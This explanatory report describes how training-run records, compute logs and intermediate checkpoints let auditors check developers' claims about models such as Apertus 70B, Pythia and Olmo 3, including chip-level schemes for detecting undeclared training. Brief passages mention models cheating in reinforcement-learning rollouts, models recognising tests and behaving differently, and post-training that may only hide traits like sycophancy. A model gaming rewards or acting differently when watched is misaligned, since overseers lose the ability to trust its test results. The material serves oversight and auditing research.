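# Training-run records as evidence for auditing how an AI model was produced

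## What a training run leaves behind

Training-run records are the files and documents that a developer, the organisation training an AI model, produces and keeps during training: compute logs, saved copies of the model, plots of its error, lists of data, configuration files and notes of decisions. The developer's engineers make most of these records for their own use, to keep the training going and to repair it when it fails. An auditor, a person or body independent of the team that trained the model, can also use them as evidence to check the developer's claims about the model.

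A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, used to predict what comes next in a text. A training run adjusts those weights using data, in one stretch or with interruptions. Afterward, many developers release the final weights or sell access to them, and keep nearly everything else private.

A worked example therefore has to come from one of the few developers that publish their records. The Swiss AI Initiative, a group of Swiss public research institutions, released Apertus 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, in September 2025. *Apertus*, the model's technical report (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), classes it as "fully open", as distinct from "open-weight" models, whose developers release the weights but not the data or code. The team published its training code, scripts that rebuild the training data, copies of the model saved partway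 through the run, its test suites and the log of the main run.

Apertus is well below the frontier. It averaged 67.5% on a group of general language tests, about the same as Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 70B (67.3%). In *Apertus 1.5*, EPFL's July 2026 announcement of an updated version, project co-lead Imanol Schlag said that the project is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Ibrahim (2026) found in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that weaknesses on key tasks still limit its competitiveness. Apertus is a useful example of the form that training records take, but a frontier run would probably produce more of them, particularly from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which the Apertus team left for future versions.

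### Collecting the data

The developer first gathers text, mostly from archived copies of the web, and filters out text it doesn't want. Software then splits the rest into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. This stage produces the data manifest, which consists of lists of sources with version numbers, the filtering code, and counts of how much text each filter removed.

One of the Apertus filters dealt with consent. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated crawlers which content to avoid. The team checked this file for the million English and million non-English web domains that supplied the most text. If the January 2025 version blocked AI crawlers, the team deleted the blocked content from every archived crawl back to 2013. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that this removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones.

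Engineers keep the manifest and the code because they may need to rebuild the data set after finding a faulty filter. The raw and half-processed text is bulkier, and they have little use for it once the final version exists. Developers seldom publish retention schedules, so outsiders mostly have to use a record's purpose to infer when the developer is likely to delete it.

### Choosing the settings

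Hyperparameters are the settings that people choose for a run, such as model size and the learning rate, which governs how far each correction moves the weights. Developers commonly test them on small models first. The Apertus team tested each major design choice separately on models with 1.5 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. It then combined the changes that helped and tested them on a model with 3 billion parameters. Based on these trials, the team chose AdEMAMix as its optimiser, the rule that turns errors into corrections of the weights. The team says no one had used AdEMAMix on a language model of this scale before.

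A training run leaves behind configuration files, code versions, trial results and the discussion that led to each choice. Configuration files tend to survive, since nobody can restart a run without them. The reasons for choices are easier to lose, because people often give them in meetings or in chat threads that a company may delete on a fixed schedule. The Apertus team wrote one down afterwards. It suspects that it set the peak learning rate for the 70B model too low, and says that a tight schedule kept it from trying more values at full scale.

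### Pre-training

Pre-training is the long stage in which the model learns to predict text. It repeats one cycle:

1. The software draws a batch of text. For Apertus 70B a batch held 2,048 passages of 4,096 tokens, or 8.4 million tokens in all. The team doubled this to 16.8 million after the first 4.4 trillion tokens.
2. The model predicts each next token, and the software measures how wrong the predictions were. Engineers call this error the loss.
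3. The optimiser adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss.
4. At set intervals the software saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that point. The Apertus team saved one every 250 steps.

Training Apertus 70B took about 1.1 million steps and 15 trillion tokens. The software logged the loss during the run, and plotting those values gives the loss curve. Engineers watch it because a sudden rise can be an early sign of a fault. They also have reason to keep it after the run, since they can compare it with the next model's curve and it takes up little space.

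Checkpoints let a training run resume after a crash. The Apertus team expected a hardware failure every few hours, while a save took a few seconds, and it used a standard formula to decide how often to save. It saved every 250 steps, which is about 24 minutes of work at the speed the team reports for its full set of processors. Resuming a run faithfully requires the full training state, which includes the weights, the running averages of past corrections kept by the AdEMAMix optimizer, and the run's position in the data. This state is much larger than the weights alone, so an older checkpoint is an obvious candidate for deletion once a newer one is safely on disk.

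The computer centre keeps its own records, such as which processors ran which job and for how long. Operators need these logs for accounting and for tracing faults. Apertus 70B trained on 2,048 and later 4,096 Nvidia GH200 processors of the Alps supercomputer in Lugano. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that the main run used about 6 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one processor working for one hour) and 6.74 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. They say the GPU-hour figure is an underestimate because it leaves out failures, downtime and early performance problems. Totals are likely to outlast the detailed machine logs, which engineers rarely need soon after a fault is fixed.

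Some records cover training that the developer discarded. While training the smaller Apertus 8B, the team switched to a less precise number format to gain speed. Throughput rose by about 26%, but after about 300 billion tokens the loss climbed sharply, so the team went back to a point before the switch and continued in the old format. The discarded training therefore contributed nothing to the final weights, and an outsider can learn of it only from the logs or the team's own account.

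### Post-training and release

Post-training shapes how the model behaves towards users. The Apertus team revised its mixture of training examples over eight rounds, then trained the model on roughly four million requests with suitable answers. It then trained the model towards answers that scored highly with a grader, which is the program, model or person that scores a model's output. For most prompts, the grader was a ready-made reward model, trained to imitate human preferences. For 72,698 prompts on contested topics, another language model, Qwen3-32B, judged answers against the team's own charter of eleven principles.

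This stage leaves example sets, grader instructions and scores. Developers that use reinforcement learning on tasks also accumulate rollouts, which are records of the model's individual attempts at a task. Engineers keep the final data set so they can repeat the training, and they read some rollouts to check whether the model is cheating. They have less reason to store earlier data mixtures and unread rollouts, but an auditor would need the earlier mixtures to find out why the developer dropped a category of examples.

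Before releasing a model, the developer tests it and someone decides whether the results are good enough. The Apertus team tested by hand whether its models would help with weapons, produce medical disinformation or make false claims about private persons, among other things, and found nothing it thought justified a delay. The records of such a decision are the prompts, the model's answers and whatever the people in charge wrote when they approved the release. Developers have a reason to keep the test results, because they will want to compare the next model with this one, but drafts and dissenting messages are more likely to be lost.

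| Record | Content | What it might show an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Data manifest and filtering code | Sources, versions, filters, token counts | Which data went in, and whether the developer applied the exclusions it claims |
| Configuration files and code versions | Hyperparameters, software, changes during the run | How the developer built the model, and when it changed course |
| Trial results | Outcomes of small test runs | What the developer knew before the main run |
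| Compute logs | Processors, job times, failures | How much computing went into the model, and whether there were undeclared runs |
| Loss curve and step logs | Error and other measurements over the run | Whether training went as described, including restarts |
| Checkpoints and full training states | Weights at points in the run, with the optimiser's memory | When an ability appeared, and whether a stretch of training can be repeated |
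| Post-training data, graders and rollouts | Examples, scoring rules, scores, recorded attempts | Which behaviour the developer rewarded |
| Test results | Prompts, answers, scores, test conditions | What the developer knew about the model's abilities, and when |
| Decision notes | Minutes, messages, approvals | Who accepted which risk, and on what evidence |

### Three questions for an audit

Auditors can use these records to answer three different questions.

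- **Provenance:** what went into the model, including its data, its computing and any earlier models it builds on?
- **Capability:** what could the model do, and at what point in its training could it do it?
- **Conduct:** did the developer do what it said it would do, or said it had done?

Testers usually examine a model by giving the finished version a set of tasks. This can establish what the model does now, provided they put enough effort into drawing out its abilities, but establishing when it gained an ability requires checkpoints or test results from that period.

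Provenance is harder to test for. The Apertus team, for example, trained its model with Goldfish loss, which leaves about 2% of tokens out of the error calculation so that the model does not memorize whole passages. To check the effect, the team planted passages from public-domain books in the data, some up to 128 times, and found that the technique suppressed word-for-word recall. An auditor who prompted the finished model with the opening of one of these passages could therefore get no match even though the passage was in the data. While a long exact match would be good evidence that a text was in the data, a failure to match proves very little about whether it was absent.

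An auditor also cannot work out from a model's scores alone how much data or computing its training used. In the trial at 3 billion parameters, the Apertus design needed 30–40% fewer tokens than a conventional one to reach the same loss.

A model's benchmark scores may not show whether its developer cleaned the training data as promised. Developers often promise to remove benchmark questions from that data, so that the model cannot score well by having seen the answers. The Apertus team tried one public set of fine-tuning examples with and without this cleaning. Across 13 benchmarks, no score changed by more than 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer that skipped the cleaning in that case would have had almost the same results, so an auditor would need the data and the filtering code to tell whether it was done.

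Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for different reasons in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They argue that risk also comes from computing hardware and company governance, so testing a model in isolation cannot settle every safety and security claim. They want auditors to see training processes, compute allocation and governance records, with more access for audits meant to give more assurance.

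### Records and summaries

Most of what developers publish about a training run is summary, such as the system card released with a model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. The people who write it know how the run ended and choose what to include. Training records are made during the run, before anyone knows which details will matter. Records can also be wrong, and a developer can alter them, but an auditor can check them against each other for contradictions.

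A good summary of training data is still useful. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish one. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) graded five of these summaries and gave Apertus's straight A's. As of March 2026, it had found none from the leading developers.

Even careful summaries lose detail. The model card, Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus 70B 2509*, lists the hardware as 4,096 GPUs, although the run began on half that number. The main text of the technical report puts the start of the second data stage at 5 trillion tokens, while an appendix puts it at step 569,655, after 5.165 trillion. The discrepancy is larger for the fine-tuning examples. The text gives a total of about 3.8 million, but the itemised table adds up to 4,184,087 and the category figures in the text add up to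 nearly 4.6 million. These look like ordinary slips from a document that went through many revisions. The team published the final mixture, so anyone can download it and count the examples to check which total is right.

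## Compute records and how auditors reconcile them

Compute is the amount of arithmetic a developer uses to train a model. An auditor can estimate it from the model's size and the amount of training data, or from how long the hardware ran. Engineers keep these two sets of figures for different purposes, so a developer that falsified one would also have to adjust the other.

### Where the figures come from

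Large computing centres run a scheduler, software that assigns processors to jobs. Its log lists who ran each job, on which processors, and when the job started and stopped. The Apertus team used a common scheduler called Slurm. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that each job could last up to 48 hours and queued the next one, and that a setting prevented two jobs with the same name and user from running at once. This setup would make an auditor's work easier because the main run should appear in the scheduler's log as a single chain of jobs without overlaps, which the auditor could match to the step numbers in the training log.

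An auditor can add up the GPU hours from this log, but the total includes time the processors spent loading the model or waiting for data. The auditor also needs the utilisation, which is the share of a processor's peak speed that went into useful arithmetic. Engineers can work it out from the tokens processed per second. Common monitoring tools use "GPU utilisation" for a different figure, the share of time in which the processor was doing anything at all. That figure can be close to 100% while the processor runs at a third of its peak speed.

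A developer that rents hardware also has invoices, and an auditor can ask the cloud company for its own copies. Invoices may include charges for reserved processors that sat idle. The Apertus team had a grant of time on the Alps supercomputer, so the nearest equivalent would be the computing centre's record of the hours it charged to the project.

Power meters provide a check that doesn't depend on the scheduler, although a meter for a whole building can't separate one job from another. The Apertus team calculated its energy figure of 5 gigawatt-hours, instead of reading it from a meter, by assuming that 4,096 processors would each draw 560 watts for 90 days. An auditor can't use that figure to confirm the hours, because the hours were one of the assumptions.

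### Two estimates for Apertus 70B

The European Commission (2025) sets out both methods in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act. The first suits dense models, which use all their parameters on every token:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Predicting a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating the corrections to the parameters takes about four more. For Apertus 70B, the result is 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

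The second method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of processors, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one processor and U the utilisation. If the number of processors changes during the run, as it did for Apertus, the developer calculates the compute for each period and adds the results.

For Nvidia's H100 processor, the guidelines use a peak of 989 trillion operations per second (989 teraFLOP/s). The GH200 processors that trained Apertus belong to the same generation, so it is reasonable to assume the same peak. An auditor without logs might guess a utilisation of 40%, which would mean that 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations took about 4.4 million GPU hours. The team reports around 6 million. Most of the difference disappears when the auditor replaces the rough figures with the team's own.

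| Basis of the figure | GPU hours |
|---|---|
| Short formula, 40% utilisation | 4.4 million |
| Team's detailed count of operations, 40% utilisation | 4.7 million |
| Detailed count, measured speed (33% utilisation) | 5.8 million |
| Reported for the main run | around 6 million |
| 90 days on 4,096 processors, overheads included | 8.8 million |

The short formula leaves out most of the computation in attention, the operation that relates each token to others in the same passage. The Apertus team's own total of 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations comes from a short script that includes this computation. The script follows a convention of counting every pair of tokens in a passage, although each token draws only on the ones before it. Halving the attention count would lower the total to about 6.5 × 10²⁴.

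Utilisation makes a larger difference. On 4,096 processors, the team measured 723 tokens per second per processor. Each token took about 449 billion operations, so each processor did about 325 trillion useful operations per second, or 33% of its peak. This brings the estimate to 5.8 million hours.

That is very close to the reported figure, perhaps because the team calculated its figure the same way. Its 6 million hours leave out failures and downtime, which suggests that the team divided tokens by speed instead of adding up the job records. If so, the match confirms the arithmetic but isn't independent evidence of the hours. An auditor would need the Slurm log for that, and should expect a higher total. The team thinks a realistic run would take about 90 days on 4,096 processors, or 8.8 million hours, even with the software already working well.

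### What a mismatch can mean

If the scheduler log contains more GPU hours than the final model required, the extra hours often have ordinary causes, such as repeating work lost in crashes, running tests on the same processors, or abandoning a stretch of training. The Apertus team, for example, discarded 300 billion tokens of training on its 8B model. At the speed the team reports, that training took about 9,500 GPU hours, all of which would appear in the log.

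Undeclared training could produce the same kind of surplus. Suppose a developer's log recorded 8.8 million hours and its model accounted for 6 million. At Apertus's measured speed, the other 2.8 million hours would be enough for 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or about half of what it would take to train another Apertus 70B. Overheads might explain all of it, but the total wouldn't be enough to tell, so the auditor would have to look at individual jobs. A crash typically leaves an error message and a restart from a recent checkpoint, while a second training run is more likely to leave long, steady jobs that save checkpoints the developer hasn't listed.

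If a log shows too few hours, the developer may have done part of the training on other hardware or overstated the amount of data. It may also have started from another model's weights while claiming to have trained from scratch, in which case someone else supplied the missing compute.

There are innocent explanations here too. A less precise number format, like the one the team tried on the 8B model, lets processors do the same arithmetic in fewer hours. A processor's peak speed also depends on the number format, so an auditor who used the wrong peak speed would misjudge utilisation.

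### Compute thresholds in law

Some laws use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model could pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, lists the resulting duties, which include testing the model, reducing its risks and reporting serious incidents. A lower figure, 10²³, is part of a rough test of whether a model counts as general-purpose. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act both set their threshold at 10²⁶.

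Training Apertus 70B took 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations. That is well above the EU's lower figure, about two-thirds of its higher one, and about one-fifteenth of the American threshold.

Developers also have to decide what to include. For the 10²⁵ threshold, the European Commission wants them to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning. If they generate training data with a model and don't publish it, they must count the compute for that as well, even for samples they threw away. They can leave out:

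- tests of the finished model, including attempts to provoke harmful behaviour
- exploratory research that only taught the staff something
- the training of reward models
- the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs they used to train this one
- repeated calculations that only save memory.

California's law also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold.

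The figure for Apertus covers only pre-training. Later stages would have to add 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to reach the EU threshold, far more than fine-tuning on about four million examples could use. The guidelines also allow an error of 30% in either direction if developers document their method and assumptions. Even with 30% added, the pre-training figure would be about 8.8 × 10²⁴, which is still below the threshold.

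A poor assumption about utilisation could still make Apertus appear to exceed the threshold. The guidelines assume 50% utilisation in their worked examples. Applied to Apertus's 6 million GPU hours, that gives about 1.07 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold. A developer that crosses it has two weeks to notify the EU's AI Office, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). An auditor should therefore ask for the speed measurements behind any hardware-based estimate, especially when the result is close to a threshold.

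### Why compute is a weak guide to capability

Legislators chose compute because developers can estimate it before training begins and outsiders can check it. It was also a fairly good predictor of what a model could do, though the guidelines call it an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" (quoted in Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*).

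One reason is that some developers get more from the same compute, as the Apertus team did in its trial at 3 billion parameters. Trained on the same data as OLMo2, an earlier fully open model, the Apertus design also reached the same loss with 30% fewer tokens at 7 billion parameters and 46% fewer at 1 billion.

Distillation, or training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, causes a bigger problem. The smaller model can gain much of its ability from the stronger model's training, but the EU's rules leave that training out of the smaller model's compute total. They also leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can download. Two models with the same official total could therefore have very different abilities.

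Reinforcement learning also makes the total harder to calculate. The model produces many attempts at a task, and the developer may use only some of them to adjust the weights. Producing an attempt takes about two operations per parameter for each token, with no correction step. An auditor who applied the factor of six only to the tokens used for corrections would miss the operations used to produce the attempts. Processor utilisation is also often lower when producing attempts than in pre-training, so it has to be measured separately.

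Erben and colleagues conclude that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. They also point to models that do more of their reasoning after release, when a user asks a question, which takes compute that no training record covers. They recommend using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny. That seems a sensible use for a compute total, since reviewers can then test what each model can do.

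### Training on hardware the auditor doesn't know about

All the checks above start with hardware the developer has declared. The Apertus team worked on a section of the Alps supercomputer with about 6,000 GPUs, while the whole machine has 10,752. Even a perfect log of that section would not record jobs run on the rest of the machine or at another centre.

An auditor can widen the search by listing every processor that the developer owns or rents and asking what each one did. The list may be incomplete, so Erben and colleagues also discuss monitoring large clusters and protecting whistleblowers. Cloud companies could confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing its data or code.

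Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a more ambitious system for governments that don't trust the developer, or each other. It would work as follows:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip pauses it and copies the part of the model's weights held in its memory. The timing has to be random, because a developer that knew the moment could load false weights.
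2. The chip calculates a hash of the copy, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the copy changes. It stores the hash where the developer can't alter it, or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust.
3. The developer keeps a training transcript, the package of data, settings and checkpoints from which parts of the run can be repeated.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random, check them for tampering and ask for the transcript that explains each hash. They can test a transcript by replaying short stretches of training on computers that both sides trust.
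5. An international group of governments keeps a directory of who owns each chip, starting from the small number of factories able to make them.

Inspectors would need to find only one chip with a snapshot from the forbidden run. Suppose a rule limits training to the compute of Apertus 70B, and a developer has as many chips as Alps. On Shavit's assumptions, that amount of compute would occupy about 214 H100 chips for a year. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of those chips will have at least one from any given month, so a chip chosen at random from all the developer's chips would have about a 1.9% chance of holding evidence. The probability that *s* inspections all miss is (1 − 0.019)ˢ, which falls below 10% after about 120 inspections spread over the year. A snapshot from before the run reached the limit doesn't show a violation, so these odds apply only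 to runs that reach at least twice the limit.

Searching worldwide would take far more work. For a run of about 10²⁵ operations hidden among 10 million chips, Shavit estimates 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require about 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

Some of the parts already existed in 2023. Nvidia had used built-in software to limit cryptocurrency mining on its processors, and several chip designers had agreed to adopt an open security component called Caliptra, which could help show that a chip runs only approved software. But developers had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. Nobody had a reliable way to tell from a chip's activity whether it was training a model or, for example, simulating the climate, so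 some chips would have to be exempt. Nobody had a proven method of detecting a forged transcript either.

Audits that could rule out serious deception were not yet possible in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues, who divide audits into four levels of assurance, wrote then that the top two were not yet technically or organisationally feasible. For now, even when the compute records agree, an auditor has to rely on the developer, its suppliers or a whistleblower to learn whether there was other hardware.

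## Intermediate checkpoints and the history of a capability

Compute records can show how much training a model went through, but not what it learned along the way. For that, an auditor needs to test checkpoints from different points in the run. With a series of them, an auditor can:

- run a test on earlier versions of the model, even if nobody had thought of the test during training
- work out roughly when a capability or behaviour appeared
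- match that date to the data and settings the developer was using
- check whether the developer ran its safety tests on the version it released.

### Running new tests on old checkpoints

*How2Everything* (2026) introduced a test of how well language models write instructions for practical tasks. The researchers ran it on existing checkpoints of OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit. The version with 7 billion parameters scored as follows:

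| Point in training | Score |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, step 9,000 | 0.09 |
| Pre-training, step 187,000 | 7.10 |
| Pre-training, step 557,000 | 8.39 |
| End of pre-training, step 928,646 | 10.43 |
| After mid-training | 22.29 |
| After post-training | 27.36 |

Mid-training is a shorter stage between pre-training and post-training, usually on more carefully selected data. During this stage, the 7B model's score more than doubled and the 1B model's score rose from 1.59 to 6.39. The 1B model's score then fell to 5.96 after post-training. Testing only the finished models would not have revealed these changes.

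An auditor could also use old checkpoints to find out when a dangerous capability appeared. Suppose researchers devised a better test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks a year after a model's release. Running the test on old checkpoints could show that the capability was present months before the release, when the developer still had time to respond.

### How checkpoint spacing limits dating

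Dense public series of checkpoints date from 2023, when Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues released *Pythia*, a set of 16 small models made for research. Each model came with 154 checkpoints, while the best earlier set in their comparison guaranteed only 30. The team saved each model before training began, at ten steps that doubled from 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens. The ten early checkpoints all fall in the first 0.4% of training.

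Those early checkpoints are useful because models learn some basic skills very quickly. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) looked at how Pythia models learn to continue a sequence that has already appeared in the text. At step 512, after 1.07 billion tokens, the models could barely do it, but an internal mechanism the skill depends on had begun to form. By the next stage, the skill had appeared. With only the evenly spaced checkpoints, the mechanism and the skill would probably have seemed to appear at the same time.

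Ai2's more recent Olmo 3 has a longer training history. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) say in *Olmo 3* that they released all the intermediate checkpoints. Pre-training the 7B model took 1,413,814 steps, and two shorter stages followed. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used 42 checkpoints from the three stages, some only 1,000 steps apart. If checkpoints were saved every 1,000 steps throughout, pre-training alone would supply about 1,400 of them.

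Step numbers can be misleading when comparing models of different sizes. The larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, was trained on about twice as many tokens per step as the 7B model. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) matches step 60,000 of the 32B model with step 119,000 of the 7B model because each had been trained on about 500 billion tokens at that point.

Ai2's record also has gaps. According to Ai2's page for a later model, *Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct*, a checkpointing issue left only the final few checkpoints to release. An auditor couldn't use these to date a behaviour that appeared early in that model's reinforcement learning.

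The Apertus team saved its 70B model every 250 steps, for a total of about 4,400 checkpoints. The Swiss AI Initiative publishes intermediate checkpoints as branches of the model's online repository, but the public series is much sparser, at least for the 8B model. The earliest public checkpoint of Apertus 8B comes after about 210 billion tokens, 1.4% of the way through pre-training. EPFL describes the public checkpoints for the updated Apertus 1.5 as "major intermediate checkpoints".

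If a model fails a test at one checkpoint and passes it at the next, the auditor knows the change happened between them. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) estimates that the change happened at the midpoint, so the error is at most half the gap. This maximum error is about 1 billion tokens for most of Pythia's training. If Apertus 8B could already do something at its first public checkpoint, an outsider can only say that it learned this within the first 210 billion tokens.

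An auditor can find when a capability appeared in a dense series of checkpoints without testing them all. They can test a checkpoint halfway through the run, then one halfway through whichever half contains the change, and so on. With 4,400 checkpoints, 13 tests would be enough to narrow the change to the interval between two consecutive checkpoints. This only works if the model keeps a capability once it has gained it, and models sometimes don't. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* found that the smallest Pythia model partly lost its ability to continue repeated sequences late in training. A safer method is to test checkpoints across the whole run first and then narrow the search.

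To date a capability, an auditor also needs checkpoints from the model's own run, because even a similar model may have learned it at a different time. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly* compared ten runs of each model size, each with a different random seed, the number that determines details such as the starting weights. The same capability appeared at different times in different runs, and in some of the smallest models it never appeared. Larger models learned earlier on average.

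### When unwanted traits appear

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, searched for traits such as evil and sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) in 17 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. For each checkpoint, they did the following:

1. They described a character to the model, such as one who wants to harm people or one who is harmless, and had the model continue the text.
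2. Another language model scored each continuation for the trait and for coherence. The researchers kept only those that passed on both.
3. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally while producing text. Subtracting the average for the harmless character from the average for the harmful one gave a direction associated with the trait, which they call a persona vector.
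4. They added this vector to the activations while the model responded to neutral prompts, and measured how much more strongly the trait showed in its responses.

Working vectors were found within the first 0.22% of pre-training, or about 13 billion tokens. The vector for evil was close to full strength from about that point, while the one for humour had barely emerged by the end of pre-training. The vectors could have formed earlier than they were detected, because the method only works on a model that can already write coherent text.

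Vectors from early checkpoints also worked on the finished, post-trained model. The researchers compared checkpoints within post-training to see which step weakened which trait. Training on example answers reduced only impoliteness. The effects for evil and sycophancy fell at the next step, when Ai2 trained the model to favour the better of two answers. If a developer claimed that post-training had removed such a trait, an auditor would have reason to suspect that it had only made the trait harder to bring out. The study shows that the early model already had an internal direction for malicious behaviour, but not that it tended to act that way.

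When Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the work on Apertus 8B, they found persona vectors in the first public checkpoint. This is consistent with an early onset but can't confirm the 0.22% figure. Among other differences from Olmo 3, the humour vectors worked better on Apertus, and post-training generally weakened the vectors' effects less. The evil vectors were an exception, since those from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished Apertus model.

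Outsiders can sometimes make their own checkpoints where the public ones are too far apart. For cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT*, researchers repeated the first 100 steps of Ai2's fine-tuning and saved the model every 25 steps. They wanted to find out when the model starts to say that it is probably being tested, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. They could retrace the run only because Ai2 had published the code and the data in its original order.

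### Linking a change to its cause

Once auditors know when a model changed, they can look up what the developer was doing at the time. Pythia is convenient for this because all 16 models were trained on their data in a fixed order, and a public tool reproduces the exact batch for each step. Biderman and colleagues found that their larger models did better on questions whose key terms appeared more often in the training data, but only after step 65,000.

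Developers often change several things at once, which makes it hard to tell which change caused an improvement. Hernández-Cano and colleagues switched Apertus to their highest-quality data after 13.5 trillion tokens and began lowering the learning rate at the same point. The 8B model's benchmark scores jumped, but the 70B model's did not. Checkpoints alone can't show whether the data or the learning rate caused the jump. Other changes to the 70B model are easier to separate. The team doubled the batch size after 4.4 trillion tokens and changed the data at around 5 trillion, so a checkpoint saved between those points would help distinguish their effects.

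*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) faces the same difficulty. It tests nine checkpoints of the researchers' own model, including some from partway through a stage, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The third of five stages introduced data resembling recordings of AI agents at work, but also lengthened the passages that the model read. The fourth and fifth stages kept the agent-style data and lengthened the passages further. If scores rose in the third stage and then stopped rising, the new data would be the more likely cause, although a small increase in passage length might have been enough.

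Retraining from a checkpoint with one thing changed gives stronger evidence. To study gender bias, Biderman and colleagues retrained the last 7% and the last 21% of some runs after changing most pronouns in the data to feminine ones, and the models scored lower on a measure of bias. Because everything else stayed the same, they could attribute the difference to the pronouns. An auditor could use the same method to test whether a suspect data set caused an unwanted behaviour, but would need the developer's hardware and full training state as well as the weights.

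### Which version did the developer test?

Developers often test checkpoints from late in development while training continues. If they then release a later version, a system card that lists every result under the model's name can make it seem that all the results came from the released version.

*Reversible Foundations* (2026) records two such differences for a family of models that its developers enlarged in stages from 2 billion to 120 billion parameters. They trained the largest model to step 5,184 but released the checkpoint from step 5,161. A gap of 23 steps is unlikely to matter much. To decide how to enlarge the 5B model, they ran experiments on its checkpoint from step 88,981, then applied the result to the checkpoint from step 101,000. If those experiments had been safety tests, an auditor would want to know whether anything had changed in the roughly 12,000 steps between.

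A model's name isn't enough to identify a version either. The benchmark tables in Ettinger and colleagues include K2-V2, a model from another open project, LLM360. According to a footnote, its base-model scores come from an updated checkpoint uploaded in January 2026, after Olmo 3 came out. The same tests on an older copy of K2-V2 might give different scores.

File size is a weak check. *Reversible Foundations* compared the file sizes of its first three public models with their parameter counts and found an almost exact match. That comparison would expose a mix-up between the 5B and 9B models, but two checkpoints of the same model are the same size. A hash can tell them apart. If a system card gave the hash of the weights behind each result, an auditor could compare it with the hash of the released weights and repeat some of the tests wherever the two differed.

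Developers can also publish test results from the snapshots. Ettinger and colleagues give separate scores for Olmo 3 after each stage of base training and each step of post-training. These tables mostly cover ordinary abilities such as mathematics and coding, but a developer could present safety test results in the same way.

### Comparing the internals of two checkpoints

Tests can only find differences that somebody thought to test for. Model diffing is a way to look for others by comparing what happens inside two models when they read the same text. A common tool for this is a crosscoder, a small additional network that describes both models' activations with one shared list of features. A feature is a recurring pattern in the activations, ideally one that corresponds to something a person can recognise. The method works like this:

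1. Researchers run the same text through both checkpoints and record the activations.
2. They train the crosscoder to reconstruct both sets of activations from as few features as possible at a time.
3. For each feature, they measure how much it contributes in each checkpoint. A feature that contributes only in the later one is a candidate for something the model learned in between.
4. They read the passages that activate the feature most strongly and try to work out what it represents.

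*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applied this to three checkpoints of a Pythia model, from after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. One feature responded to the word fragment "-ans", as in "vans". Its share of the effect fell from 0.53 in the earliest checkpoint to 0.33 and then 0.15, so the model came to rely on it less. When the checkpoints were far apart, the method was less accurate and more of the crosscoder's features went unused. Replacing the model's activations with the crosscoder's version mostly raised the loss by less than 0.2, but by around 0.35 for the most distant checkpoints. An auditor would therefore get better results from checkpoints shortly before and after a change than from the two ends of a run.

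Crosscoders can also compare models with different designs. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared a Llama model with a Qwen model, using 100 million pairs of activations. This might help with a model like the one in *Reversible Foundations*, whose size changed during its history. The researchers used another language model, Claude, to suggest what each feature meant. They tested these guesses by strengthening or weakening the relevant features and checking whether the model's behaviour changed as expected. Without that test, an auditor would know that two checkpoints differ internally, but not whether the difference affects behaviour.

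### Where checkpoint evidence fails

A checkpoint that passes a test without having seen the answers has the capability, but one that fails may have it too, because the tester may not have found the right way to bring it out. This problem is worst for checkpoints from pre-training, which have learned to continue text and often don't treat a question as something to answer. When scores rise sharply after mid-training or post-training, the model may have learned only to respond in the expected format. Researchers also disagree about whether some apparent jumps in ability come from all-or-nothing scoring.

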